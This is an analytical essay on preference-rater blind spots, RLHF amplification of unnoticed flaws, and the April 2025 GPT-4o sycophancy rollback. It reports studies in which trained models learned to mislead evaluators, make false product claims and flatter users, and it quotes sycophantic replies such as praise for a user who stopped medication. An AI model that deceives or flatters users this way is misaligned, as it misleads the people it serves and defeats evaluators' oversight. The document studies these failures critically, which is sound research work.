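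Google's safety experts also labeled the conversations. In about 105 of them (30 percent), an expert chose unsafe and most of the crowd chose safe. The reverse happened in about 14 (4 percent). Most of the crowd may have overlooked harms in some of the 105. In others, they may have seen the same content and thought it acceptable, especially since the questions included ones about things like endorsing a brand, which breaks company policy but which people may not consider wrong.

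To tell these explanations apart, a researcher could show raters the passage that worried the expert and ask again whether they had missed it or had seen it and thought it was fine, which would mean they disagree with the expert. An open question should come first, as with the surgeons who missed the loose screw.

### Raters under strain

A rater's ability to notice flaws may also change from week to week. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that sustained distress, for instance from long exposure to prompts about abuse or suicide, shifts what raters prefer. They expect distressed raters to favor replies that acknowledge feelings at once, validate the user without conditions and delay practical advice.

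Their argument about averaging is simple. Let $f$ be the share of labels that people give while under strain, and $\delta$ the change that strain makes to the chance of choosing a particular reply. If raters would otherwise choose the reply with probability $p_0$, the data show

$$\bar p = p_0 + f\delta$$

If strain affects 20 percent of the labels and raises a reply's chance of winning those comparisons by 15 percentage points, a reply that would otherwise win half its comparisons wins 53 percent. Collecting ten times as many labels gives a more precise estimate of the 53 percent but doesn't bring it back to 50.

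Raters who share a vendor, a schedule and a stream of upsetting prompts may make similar judgments, so a large workforce can provide less independent information than its size suggests. In Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's illustration, 1,000 raters working in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between members of a group, provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. The correlation makes the shift harder to measure but does not change its average size.

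All these numbers are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have not measured such a shift in any workforce, and most of the evidence they cite about distress comes from content moderation rather than preference rating. They propose an audit that would give a model 200 prompts about trauma, loneliness, neutral subjects and borderline safety questions, sample at least five replies to each, and measure features such as how early a reply offers validation. If the hypothesis is right, the emotional style should be strongest on the distressing prompts.

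Even a positive result would not show that distressed raters caused the warm style, because a company can make its model warm on purpose. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk accept this and say that attributing the style to raters would require data on individual raters or controlled experiments. With data on individual raters, researchers could check whether a person's choices drift as she sees more distressing material. If her choices stay stable once researchers account for topic, model version and guideline changes, the hypothesis becomes less likely.

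The proposed shift differs from ethical fading. A distressed rater may prefer a soothing reply because she would like to be soothed herself, even if she notices everything wrong with it. But the formula applies equally to any influence that pushes many raters in the same direction, including an instruction to look for helpfulness.

### Testing with planted flaws

Background, consistency and self-description are poor guides to what a rater will notice, so a company would do better to test noticing directly, by putting known flaws into realistic answers and seeing how candidates respond. There appears to be no published trial of this with preference raters, so the design has to draw on related research.

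Candidates should work under the real task instructions. OpenAI's screening for InstructGPT asked people to flag sensitive speech, which told them what to look for. *Measuring value sensitivity in medicine* describes a better approach. Researchers gave nurses and hospital managers realistic cases without saying that the cases raised moral issues. A candidate rater should likewise see two renewal emails and the usual question about which is more helpful.

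Her choice alone won't show whether she noticed the false deadline. After she finishes all her comparisons, the company can show her some of them again and ask what, if anything, is wrong with each answer, and only then ask about deception. If she chose the dishonest email but mentions the deadline in answer to the first question, she probably saw it and decided that it mattered less. If she mentions it only when asked about deception, she may have missed it. She may notice things on a second reading that she overlooked the first time, so this method will undercount misses.

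The flaws should vary in how obvious they are. The exploratory study *Moral intensity and ethical sensitivity in pre-service therapeutic sciences clinicians* found that trainees showed more ethical sensitivity when a case had greater moral intensity, which includes how serious and how likely the consequences are. People could pass a test full of dramatic harms and still miss a subtle lie in a sales email. The test also needs harmless answers that resemble the flawed ones, such as an email with a deadline that the user supplied, so that a candidate can't get a perfect score by objecting to every deadline.

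Twenty planted flaws would be enough to identify very weak candidates but not to rank good ones. A candidate who notices half of such flaws will usually catch 6 to 14 of the 20, while one who notices 80 percent will usually catch 13 to 19. We also don't know whether skill at spotting one kind of flaw carries over to others.

A single test at hiring is not enough, because raters develop routines, may become numb to countdown emails, and work under quotas that the test didn't impose. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest hiding repeated items among ordinary tasks, at 5 to 8 percent of each rater's work, and estimate that repeating 5 percent of items would add $250 to a $5,000 project. Items with planted flaws could be hidden in the same way, though writing good flaws would cost more. The flaws would have to change often, because raters learn to recognize test items and may warn one another.

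Mixing backgrounds can help as well, provided the company doesn't then discard what the minority sees. Suppose one rater in five notices a flaw, and five people independently review each answer. The chance that at least one of them notices is

$$1-(1-0.2)^5 \approx 0.67$$

The chance that a majority notices is only about 6 percent, so a company that follows the majority would lose nearly all the benefit. A company that sends an answer for further review whenever anyone reports a problem would catch the flaw two times in three, but it would also get more false alarms. If each rater wrongly objects to 5 percent of good answers, at least one of the five will object to about 23 percent of them. If all five have spent years in marketing, their chances of noticing are not independent, and having five reviewers helps less.

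### Who writes the answer key

In any test of this kind, someone has to decide what counts as a flaw. If the developer's staff decide alone, a candidate can lose points for noticing something the staff overlooked, which is also a weakness of OpenAI's screening for InstructGPT.

Google's safety experts illustrate the risk, since they also write guidelines for raters. If the company had kept only raters who agreed with them, it might have gained people who could see what was wrong in the 105 conversations that the crowd passed. But it would also have selected against people who objected to the 14 that the experts passed. Some of those objections were probably mistakes, and some may have identified harms that the experts had missed. The company would need to reread those 14 conversations to find out, and it should look there first for its own blind spots.

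This objection is weaker for some flaws than for others. It is reasonable to mark a candidate down for missing that the user mentioned a Friday deadline, since that doesn't depend on the developer's taste. But people can disagree about whether a friendly tone exploits loneliness. For questions like that, the company could score only the flaws a candidate misses and have someone read her unexpected objections instead of counting them as errors.

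It could also ask outsiders to plant some of the flaws. A consumer-protection lawyer and a group of pensioners would probably choose different flaws than an engineer would. But they would have blind spots too, and nobody can plant a flaw they don't recognize.

Selecting raters who notice more may also make the labels stricter overall, and these raters may be less like the public in what they find useful or offensive. A company could avoid some of this by having the raters who notice the most report flaws and a broader group judge which answer is more helpful.

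## A worked example: from an unnoticed flaw to a trained model

The effect on the model depends on how many raters catch the invented Friday deadline. A short calculation for the renewal email, using made-up inputs, shows roughly how many must catch it for the effect to reverse.

### How many raters have to notice

Suppose email A is 1 unit more helpful than email B, on the scale that the Bradley-Terry formula uses, and a rater who notices the deadline takes off 3 units. For her, A is 2 units worse than B, and she picks it with probability $\sigma(-2)$, or 12 percent of the time. For a rater who misses the deadline, A is 1 unit better, and he picks it with probability $\sigma(1)$, or 73 percent of the time. If a share $p$ of raters notice, the chance that a label favors A is

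$$P(A \succ B) = p\,\sigma(-2) + (1-p)\,\sigma(1)$$

The reward model learns from the pooled labels. If it fits them exactly, its score for A minus its score for B equals $\ln\frac{P}{1-P}$.

| Raters who notice | Labels that favor A | Learned reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12% | −2.00 |
| 50% | 43% | −0.30 |
| 38% | 50% | 0 |
| 30% | 55% | +0.19 |
| 0% | 73% | +1.00 |

The sign changes when about 38 percent of raters notice. If fewer do, training rewards the dishonest email.

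Raters who see the deadline but hardly mind it can have the same effect. If every rater saw it but subtracted only 0.8 units for it, A would again win 55 percent of comparisons.

### Serious flaws get little extra weight

A worse flaw can require nearly as many attentive raters to turn the reward gap negative. Suppose email A instead tricked pensioners into revealing their bank details, which lowers A's value by 30 units for a rater who notices. Averaged over all raters, A's value falls below B's once one rater in 30 notices. But the reward gap turns negative only when 32 percent notice, compared with 38 percent for the false deadline. A rater who sees the trick will almost always choose B, but she still supplies only one label per comparison, however strongly she objects. If 10 percent of raters notice, A wins 66 percent of comparisons.

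*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves a general version of this. It calls factors such as whether a rater noticed the deadline "hidden context". It shows that, with unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, the reward model ranks answers by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory that here means the average probability that an answer beats each of the others. It also proves that no method that learns only from such comparisons can always recover the ranking by average value. Even in the original example, the Borda ranking and the ranking by average value disagree when between 33 and 38 percent of raters notice the deadline.

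Their example is an imaginary chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and slightly prefer answers that don't mention a grant for poorer students. The chatbot learns not to mention the grant, although the few students who need it lose far more than the others gain.

Siththaranjan and colleagues don't think this way of counting is always wrong, because giving more weight to strong feelings could let a few people with extreme views decide the outcome. This defense is fair when everyone has seen the same thing and disagrees about it, but much weaker when the few who object are the only ones who noticed the problem.

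### How training enlarges a small gap

The tuned model doesn't simply copy the raters' percentages. The result also depends on the penalty for straying from the starting point, which is usually the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much the tuned model's probabilities differ from the original ones. If training finds the best possible trade-off between reward and penalty, the odds of A over B become

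$$\frac{\pi_{\text{tuned}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{tuned}}(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{start}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(B)} \times e^{(r_A-r_B)/\beta}$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the model writes an answer and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Take $\beta = 0.1$ as an illustration. If half the raters notice the deadline, training multiplies the odds of A by about 0.05. If 30 percent notice, it multiplies them by 6.7. A model that began by writing A and B equally often would end up writing A 5 percent of the time in the first case and 87 percent in the second, although the raters' own choices differ by only 12 points.

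A penalty of 0.1 in effect raises the raters' odds to the tenth power. With a penalty of 1, the same model would write A 55 percent of the time, as often as raters chose it. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) shows that KL-penalized training can exaggerate a majority preference even when the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly. In extreme cases the minority's choice disappears from the model's output. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk apply the same formula to raters under strain. In their example, the shift from 50 to 53 percent adds 0.12 to the reward gap, which would multiply the odds by 3.3 at a penalty of 0.1.

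Some evidence suggests that real reward models behave this way. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, studied a different flaw, agreement with a user's false belief. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with public reward models. On about 30 to 40 percent of the questions, the agreeing replies had the higher average score. The researchers then had a model write several replies and kept the highest-scoring one. As they considered more replies, agreement became more common on the questions where agreeing replies had scored higher, and less common on the rest. An average over all questions could hide the increase, because the process improves some answers and worsens others.

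### Random mistakes and shared omissions

Careless labeling has a different effect. Suppose every rater notices the deadline, but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels come out backwards at random, for instance because people click the wrong button. If $P$ is the chance that a label would otherwise favor A, the chance after these mistakes is $P'$, where

$$P' - \tfrac12 = (1-2\varepsilon)\left(P - \tfrac12\right)$$

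If fewer than half the labels flip at random, the factor $1-2\varepsilon$ is positive, so the reward gap shrinks but keeps its sign, given enough data. Flipping 40 percent of the labels shrinks the gap from −2 to −0.31, about as much as when half the raters miss the deadline. Unlike random flips at these rates, missed deadlines can reverse the sign, because they all favor A.

Random mistakes in the labels still harm the trained model. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports tests of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on the labeled pairs without a separate reward model. Against a model trained on clean labels, a model trained with 10 percent of labels flipped won 45.9 percent of comparisons, and one trained with 30 percent flipped won 34.5 percent. An even match would be 50 percent.

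Developers can correct for mistakes of this kind. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) assumes a known flip rate and subtracts the expected effect of flipped labels. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that rates of 5 to 20 percent cover most real data. However, a single rate for the whole dataset can't correct for a flaw that many raters miss. When 30 percent of raters notice the deadline, the labels for the two emails look like those of fully attentive raters with 56 percent flipped. If such pairs make up 2 percent of the dataset, they add only about 1 percentage point to its overall error rate, so a company could have a low average error rate and still reward invented deadlines.

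*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) found that a method that performs well under random flips didn't perform well when an attacker concentrated the flips on chosen pairs. Raters who overlook invented deadlines also make concentrated errors, though they aren't attackers. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) estimates a flip probability for each pair and can reverse the direction of training where the estimate exceeds one half. This could in principle correct the email example, but if raters consistently approve invented deadlines, the data may contain little evidence that those labels are wrong.

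### Voting and flagging

Majority voting makes the wrong choice more likely when fewer than 38 percent of raters notice the flaw. At 30 percent, a single rater picks A 55 percent of the time, a majority of five picks it 59 percent, and a majority of 101 about 83 percent. If the company trained on the majority votes of five-person panels, the reward gap would grow from 0.19 to 0.36, and training would multiply the odds of A by 36 instead of 6.7. Voting helps when half the raters notice, because a majority of five then picks A only 36 percent of the time.

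The company could instead ask raters to flag anything deceptive, and then block any answer that gets enough flags. The table assumes that five raters read each answer, that 30 percent of raters notice and flag the false deadline, and that each rater wrongly flags 5 percent of clean answers.

| Flags needed to stop an answer | Dishonest emails stopped | Clean answers stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 23% |
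| 2 | 47% | 2% |
| 3 (a majority) | 16% | 0.1% |

Acting on any single flag catches the most dishonest emails, but it creates a lot of extra work if the flaw is rare. If 2 emails in 100 contain an invented deadline, this rule stops about 24 of the 100, and a second reader would have to sort through them to find the fewer than 2 that are dishonest. Requiring two flags leaves that reader about 3 emails in 100, but misses more than half of the dishonest ones.

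All these percentages assume that one person's miss doesn't make another's more likely, which is probably false of raters who share a goal frame. Suppose that each rater has a 50 percent chance of noticing the flaw in half of the company's teams, and a 10 percent chance in the other half. The average is still 30 percent, but the chance that at least one of five teammates flags the email falls from 83 to 69 percent. If teammates always notice or miss the flaw together, that chance falls to 30 percent, the same as with a single rater.

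Making raters more independent would improve flagging, but it would not correct the reward model, because A would still win 55 percent of the individual labels.

### Objectives that leave something out

When nobody notices the deadline, honesty has no influence on the reward. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, analyze objectives that omit something people care about. In their model, a person values several attributes of the world, and a machine pursues an objective that includes only some of them. They prove that the person eventually ends up worse off, by as much as one likes, under these conditions:

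- The attributes compete, so that changing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, the set of feasible states above any given level of utility is compact.)
- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough to do the damage.
- The machine keeps optimizing until its objective approaches the highest value it can reach, or grows without limit.

Under these conditions, it doesn't matter which attributes the designer included, though overall value may well improve at first. In the paper's example of a system that recommends content, the objective includes advertising revenue and engagement quality but omits diversity and community well-being. Overall value rises early on, then levels off and falls as the system sacrifices the omitted attributes.

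A sales email only partly meets these conditions. Honesty and persuasion don't always compete, since stating the price clearly can serve both. Developers also stop training long before reaching any theoretical maximum. The theorem is a good reason not to keep optimizing an incomplete objective, but it doesn't imply that a particular model will invent deadlines.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that optimization can be safe if the machine leaves the omitted attributes unchanged, or if people update the objective often enough and the machine doesn't waste resources. A KL penalty is a crude way to keep the omitted attributes unchanged, because it discourages all changes, good or bad. To update the objective, a company could read the model's emails between rounds of training and add whatever its guidelines had missed. This only works if the people who read the emails notice more than the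 raters did.

An objective can also go wrong by including too much. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which a small reward for something useful only as a means leads a system to pursue the means and never reach the real goal. Urgency in a sales email is also only a means. If raters reward it for its own sake, a model can learn to add it when there is no reason to hurry.

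### Experiments with trained models

The theory suggests that models may learn to look good to raters instead of being good. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) proves that when raters see only part of what a system does and ordinary RLHF chooses the wrong behavior, the system must be making its work look better than it is, going too far to justify itself to raters, or both. The raters in this example can read the whole renewal email, but they don't see what happens to the customers.

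Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested the idea with people. In one task, a model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers. 35 evaluators had three minutes per answer to decide whether it was right. In another task, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program worked. The table shows how often people approved wrong answers before and after RLHF.

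| Task and reward used in training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model based on judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model based on general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models hardly became more accurate, and the evaluators spent at least as much effort on the trained models' answers as on the originals'.

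Later work has seriously weakened this result. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the original study's code and found that it cut the passages so short that 86 to 88 percent of the questions became unanswerable. The reward models never received the passages, so they could reward arguments only for sounding right. Chandna and colleagues reran the general reward model setting with full passages and a newer language model, and accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent. They did not repeat the human evaluation or rerun the other two settings, and they still consider the underlying risk plausible. Wen's team told them that the reward model's limited information was part of the design, but the 2024 paper doesn't mention this.

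In the email example, a reward model without the passage is like a group of raters in which nobody notices the flaw. The original experiment is reasonable evidence about that extreme case, but weak evidence about ordinary training, where some raters do notice.

Another experiment is close to the same extreme. In Liang, Hu and colleagues' *Machine Bullshit* (2025), an assistant in a simulated shop advised customers who could see only the products' prices. Before training, when the assistant had no information about a feature the customer wanted, it claimed that the product had the feature in 20.9 percent of cases. When it had information that the feature was missing, it still made the claim in 11.8 percent of cases. After training for immediate customer satisfaction, these figures rose to 84.5 and 67.9 percent. The customers couldn't have noticed the false claims at the time, however alert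 they were to ethics.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, ran the experiment closest to the renewal email example. They had two models write sales pitches for real products, and GPT-4o-mini, playing 20 different customers, chose between pairs of pitches. They then trained the models on the pitches that most customers preferred. Depending on the training method, the share of pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 0.91 to as much as 1.43 percent for one model and from 2.28 to as much as 2.60 percent for the other. The abstract reports a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing alongside a 6.3 percent increase in sales, but those figures come from different training methods. The rise in deception is worrying, but it amounts to at most about one additional pitch in 200.

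The effect may have been much larger in the simulated shop because the training was stronger or because false claims were already common there. In both experiments the preferences favored some false statements, but nobody tested whether human raters had overlooked an ethical problem because they were pursuing another goal.

### What counteracts the effect

Separate safety training can account for ethical objections missing from helpfulness labels. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on Anthropic's comparisons and tested them on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained only on helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer above the safe one 52.4 percent of the time. Adding the harmlessness labels reduced this to 25.1 percent. They also tried reward models that predict a range of scores for each answer, which lets developers judge an answer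 by the low end of its range. With the same combined data, one version favored the harmful answer only 13.4 percent of the time and was almost as accurate about helpfulness. This could help with the renewal email if 30 percent of raters notice the deadline, because their objections would widen the range for A, but it can't help if no raters notice.

A developer can also subtract a penalty from the reward, much as a separate cost model does. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that keeps a flaw from becoming more common than it was before training. For the two emails, this penalty equals the reward gap, which is only 0.19 when 30 percent of raters notice the invented deadline. But the developer needs a reliable way to detect invented deadlines, and they warn that training may exploit the detector's mistakes.

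Honest answers are often better in other ways too. If B were as helpful as A apart from the deadline, raters who missed the deadline would split evenly, and any who noticed it would shift the overall preference towards B. With 30 percent noticing, the reward gap would be −0.56 instead of +0.19. The rerun of Wen's experiment is encouraging for the same reason. Once the models had the full passages, raising the reward also made them more accurate. This doesn't help with flaws that make an answer more appealing, as the false deadline does.

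Limiting optimization also helps. With a penalty of 1 instead of 0.1, training would multiply the odds of A by only 1.2 when 30 percent of raters notice. The result also depends on how often the model wrote A before training. If it wrote A once for every 1,000 times it wrote B, multiplying the odds by 6.7 would still leave the dishonest email rare. But if no rater noticed, training with a penalty of 0.1 would multiply the odds by about 22,000, and the same model would write A about 96 percent of the time.

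A strong penalty also preserves flaws that raters do notice. If every rater noticed the deadline, training with a penalty of 0.1 would practically eliminate email A, but with a penalty of 1, a model that started out equally likely to write either email would still write A 12 percent of the time. A company that doesn't know what its raters notice therefore can't choose the right penalty from the labels alone.

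## User ratings and the GPT-4o update of April 2025

Hired raters work under guidelines, and a company can test what they notice. Neither is true of ChatGPT's users, whose ratings OpenAI gave more weight in training in April 2025. Within days it withdrew the resulting update to GPT-4o, then the default model, because the answers were sycophantic, meaning they flattered users or agreed with them too readily. OpenAI published two accounts of what happened, so outsiders can compare the users' ratings with the opinions of the company's testers.

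### What the update changed

The fuller account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that several reward signals score ChatGPT's answers during training on criteria such as whether they are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The signals' relative weights shape how the model behaves. The April update combined changes to the use of feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations and the freshness of its data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that users can press after an answer.

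Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) give a simpler explanation: OpenAI had put too much weight on conversations that users liked. OpenAI has not published a comparison with a model trained without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so we can't tell how much of the flattery came from those ratings.

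Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared sets of prompts, generally looked good. An A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version, also looked good. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily. None of the tests required for a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well.

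OpenAI said that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told the New York Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy in this version. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became a formal objection.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI had decided that the model's behavior was a problem, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the last couple of updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, which implies that the earlier version had problems too.

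Users had meanwhile posted screenshots of the answers. CNN (2025) reports that when one user said they had stopped their medication and begun a spiritual awakening, ChatGPT replied, "I am so proud of you." Another user claimed to have sacrificed three cows and two cats to save a toaster, and ChatGPT answered that this wasn't wrong and showed what the user valued. Gerken, in *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled*, mentions that ChatGPT praised a user for getting angry at someone who had asked for directions. The screenshots don't show how common such replies were, because people tend to share the strangest answers and some of these users were plainly testing the chatbot. The answer about medication is the most serious, because a person who really had stopped taking it might have stayed off it because of the praise.

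### What a thumbs-up leaves out

A user who presses thumbs-up reports only that they liked the answer. The button doesn't prompt them to consider whether the answer is true, what will happen if they follow it, or how it will affect others. InstructGPT's contractors could flag harmful advice separately from their ranking, but a user who likes an answer and also sees something wrong with it has to choose between thumbs-up and thumbs-down. Many users don't rate answers at all, and those who do may not be typical.

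The user also has a stake in the answer, which a hired rater usually doesn't. The marketer who asked for the renewal email may well approve of the invented Friday deadline, but the elderly customers who receive the email can't rate it. Similarly, when a user rates advice about a quarrel, the other person in the quarrel never sees that advice.

### Advice that takes the user's side

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments, with 1,604 participants in total, on how people respond to an AI that endorses their conduct in a conflict. The final version, published in *Science* under the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), adds a third experiment.

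In the first experiment, participants imagined that they had written one of four posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged each writer to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had taken the writer's side. Participants read either GPT-4o's approving answer or a rewritten one that agreed with the forum. The added experiment used the same posts and told participants either that the reply came from a person or that it came from an AI. In the live experiment, participants recalled a conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers instructed the chatbot to treat the participant's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite.

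The table shows the estimated effect of the approving answer compared with the disapproving one, on scales from 1 to 7.

| Experiment | Belief that one was right | Willingness to make amends | Rated quality of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict (804 people) | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labeled as human or AI (801) | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 |
| Own conflict, live chat (800) | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 |

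People who received approval also trusted the AI more and were more willing to use it again. When participants wrote to the other person, 75 percent of those who had read a disapproving answer apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had read an approving one. Telling people that the answer came from an AI lowered their opinion of the answer but did not significantly reduce its influence.

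These large, preregistered experiments are good evidence that people give higher ratings to advice that takes their side, but weaker evidence that approval does harm. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, so some of the difference may come from disapproval making people feel guilty. The live experiment also deliberately used ambiguous conflicts, so some participants may have had nothing to apologize for. A chatbot that condemns the user whatever happened doesn't give good advice either, so people had some reason to rate it lower.

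*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping team, included a neutral chatbot. In a study of 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic chatbot did not make them blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less than a conversation with the neutral one. Blame and perspective-taking are different measures from willingness to apologize, so this doesn't refute the earlier result, but it suggests that disapproval accounted for part of it.

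Ibrahim and colleagues did find an effect over a longer period, when people discussed personal problems with a chatbot 12 times over three weeks. Those who used a sycophantic chatbot ended up slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than those who used a neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a 7-point scale). The sycophantic chatbot's advice was also more self-focused and less considerate of others.

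Sycophantic advice doesn't always make people's judgment worse, though. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 participants AI advice on decisions in 30 settings. Although the advice was sycophantic, it brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together. The results are consistent with users correcting for the flattery on average and still learning from the advice.

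### Why people rate flattery highly

Users might fail to notice that an answer is flattering, or they might notice and like it anyway. They might also be unable to tell from one reply that it will do harm.

*Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that users can fail to notice sycophancy. In the study, 24 students fixed faulty machine-learning programs with two chatbots, one that endorsed their misconceptions and one that corrected them. The students did worse with the first, but 71 percent noticed no difference between the two, and on average they rated both equally helpful. However, these students were novices who didn't know the right answers, so their failure to notice looks more like ignorance than ethical fading.

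Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) also reports that participants in Cheng's experiments called the approving and disapproving chatbots objective equally often, which it takes as a sign that they couldn't recognize sycophancy. But in the live experiment the researchers had told both chatbots what verdict to reach, so neither was more objective than the other. And someone who believes he was right will naturally see an answer that agrees with him as objective.

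When researchers ask directly, people recognize flattery easily. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated highly sycophantic chatbots 2.3 standard deviations more sycophantic than others. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, Yu and Rau (2026) showed about 1,000 people replies ranging from critical to gushing. Trust and perceived competence rose with mild support and fell as the praise became extreme. But their questionnaire also asked whether the AI was siding with the user "just to please me", which may have made people more suspicious than they would be when pressing a rating button.

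There is stronger evidence that many people like the approval itself. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people talk briefly to three unlabeled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and choose which to continue with. The sycophantic one received 54.6 percent of the choices. People who chose it were especially likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) cites several studies in which some people who detected sycophancy grew skeptical and others welcomed it. One participant described the chatbot as "manipulating you, just not in a bad way". *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found a similar split in online discussions of ChatGPT, where some users valued the validation as a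 kind of therapy and others worried that it reinforced bad decisions.

Thumbs ratings from real users bear on the third explanation. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analyzed ratings of Anthropic's chatbot Claude, looking for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs or lead them to hand over decisions that should reflect their own values. These conversations received more thumbs-up than average. But ratings fell well below average when users had acted on Claude's words and showed signs of regret, for instance after sending a message Claude had drafted and realizing that it didn't sound like them. When users had adopted a false belief and acted on it, ratings stayed above average, and most of these users still held the belief. This evidence is observational and comes from people who chose to rate, but it fits the idea that users rate an answer lower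 once they can see the harm it did.

The evidence therefore favors a combination of the second and third explanations. Many users recognize approval and enjoy it, but can't tell from one reply how it will affect their judgment or relationships. Dan Jurafsky, senior author of Cheng's study, told Stanford University that users know models flatter them but don't realize that the flattery makes them more self-centered. Failure to foresee harm doesn't explain every case, since anyone can see the danger in praising a person for stopping medication.

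Cheng and colleagues found that the approving answers were less likely to mention the other person or consider their perspective, so users may have stopped thinking about that person's side, which would be a form of ethical fading. But none of these studies compared a thumbs button with a question such as "Is this advice fair to the other person?", so we can't say that being asked only for approval caused anyone to overlook an ethical flaw.

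This makes the A/B result easier to understand. People who try an update briefly may enjoy warmth that annoys them after a week, and an average can hide a minority who strongly dislike the update. OpenAI hasn't said whether thumbs ratings fell after the full release. The complaints came from vocal users, and most people may have continued to like the answers.

### The decision to release

OpenAI writes that it considered withholding the update because of the testers' doubts but decided that the positive results from users mattered more. In the terms used for raters, its managers noticed the possible flaw but judged that it was outweighed.

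OpenAI nevertheless weighed the evidence badly when it treated the A/B test result as a reason to overrule the testers. Users would probably like an improved update, but they would also like one that flattered them, so the test couldn't show that the testers were wrong. If the testers suspected flattery, they should have expected approval to rise.

A limited form of fading is still possible, because the managers may have classed the problem as a business matter, in the way Tenbrunsel and Messick describe. The tests that could block a release at OpenAI mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users, and the company treated personality as a matter of product quality. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the share of users who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure of success. A manager who saw the testers' complaint as one about style might never have asked whether flattery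 could hurt someone. But OpenAI had discussed the risks of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", and its rules for model behavior discouraged sycophancy. The managers knew of the danger in general, and there is no record of what they thought about it when they approved the update. Ordinary misjudgment under commercial pressure is enough to explain the decision.

### What OpenAI changed

In its first account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It also planned to let users choose among several personalities. The second account added changes to how it approves releases:

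- It would add tests for sycophancy to its release process.
- Problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality could block a release, even if A/B tests looked good and the only evidence was testers' judgment.
- Some users could volunteer to try a version and comment on it before release.
- Release notes would describe known limitations, including those of small updates.

The second change is the most relevant here because it gives testers' doubts a formal role, which they lacked in April. It depends on testers noticing the problem and managers acting on their concerns, but it can catch a flaw that nobody has written a test for.

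Measuring long-term satisfaction is a less convincing remedy. In the three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, people who used the sycophantic chatbot consistently found their conversations more helpful than people who used the neutral one did, and they felt increasingly understood. A company that measured their satisfaction at the end would still have rewarded the flattery. Offering a choice of personalities would not help people who prefer the sycophantic one either. To learn how responses affect people other than the user, OpenAI would need to ask a different question or ask different people.

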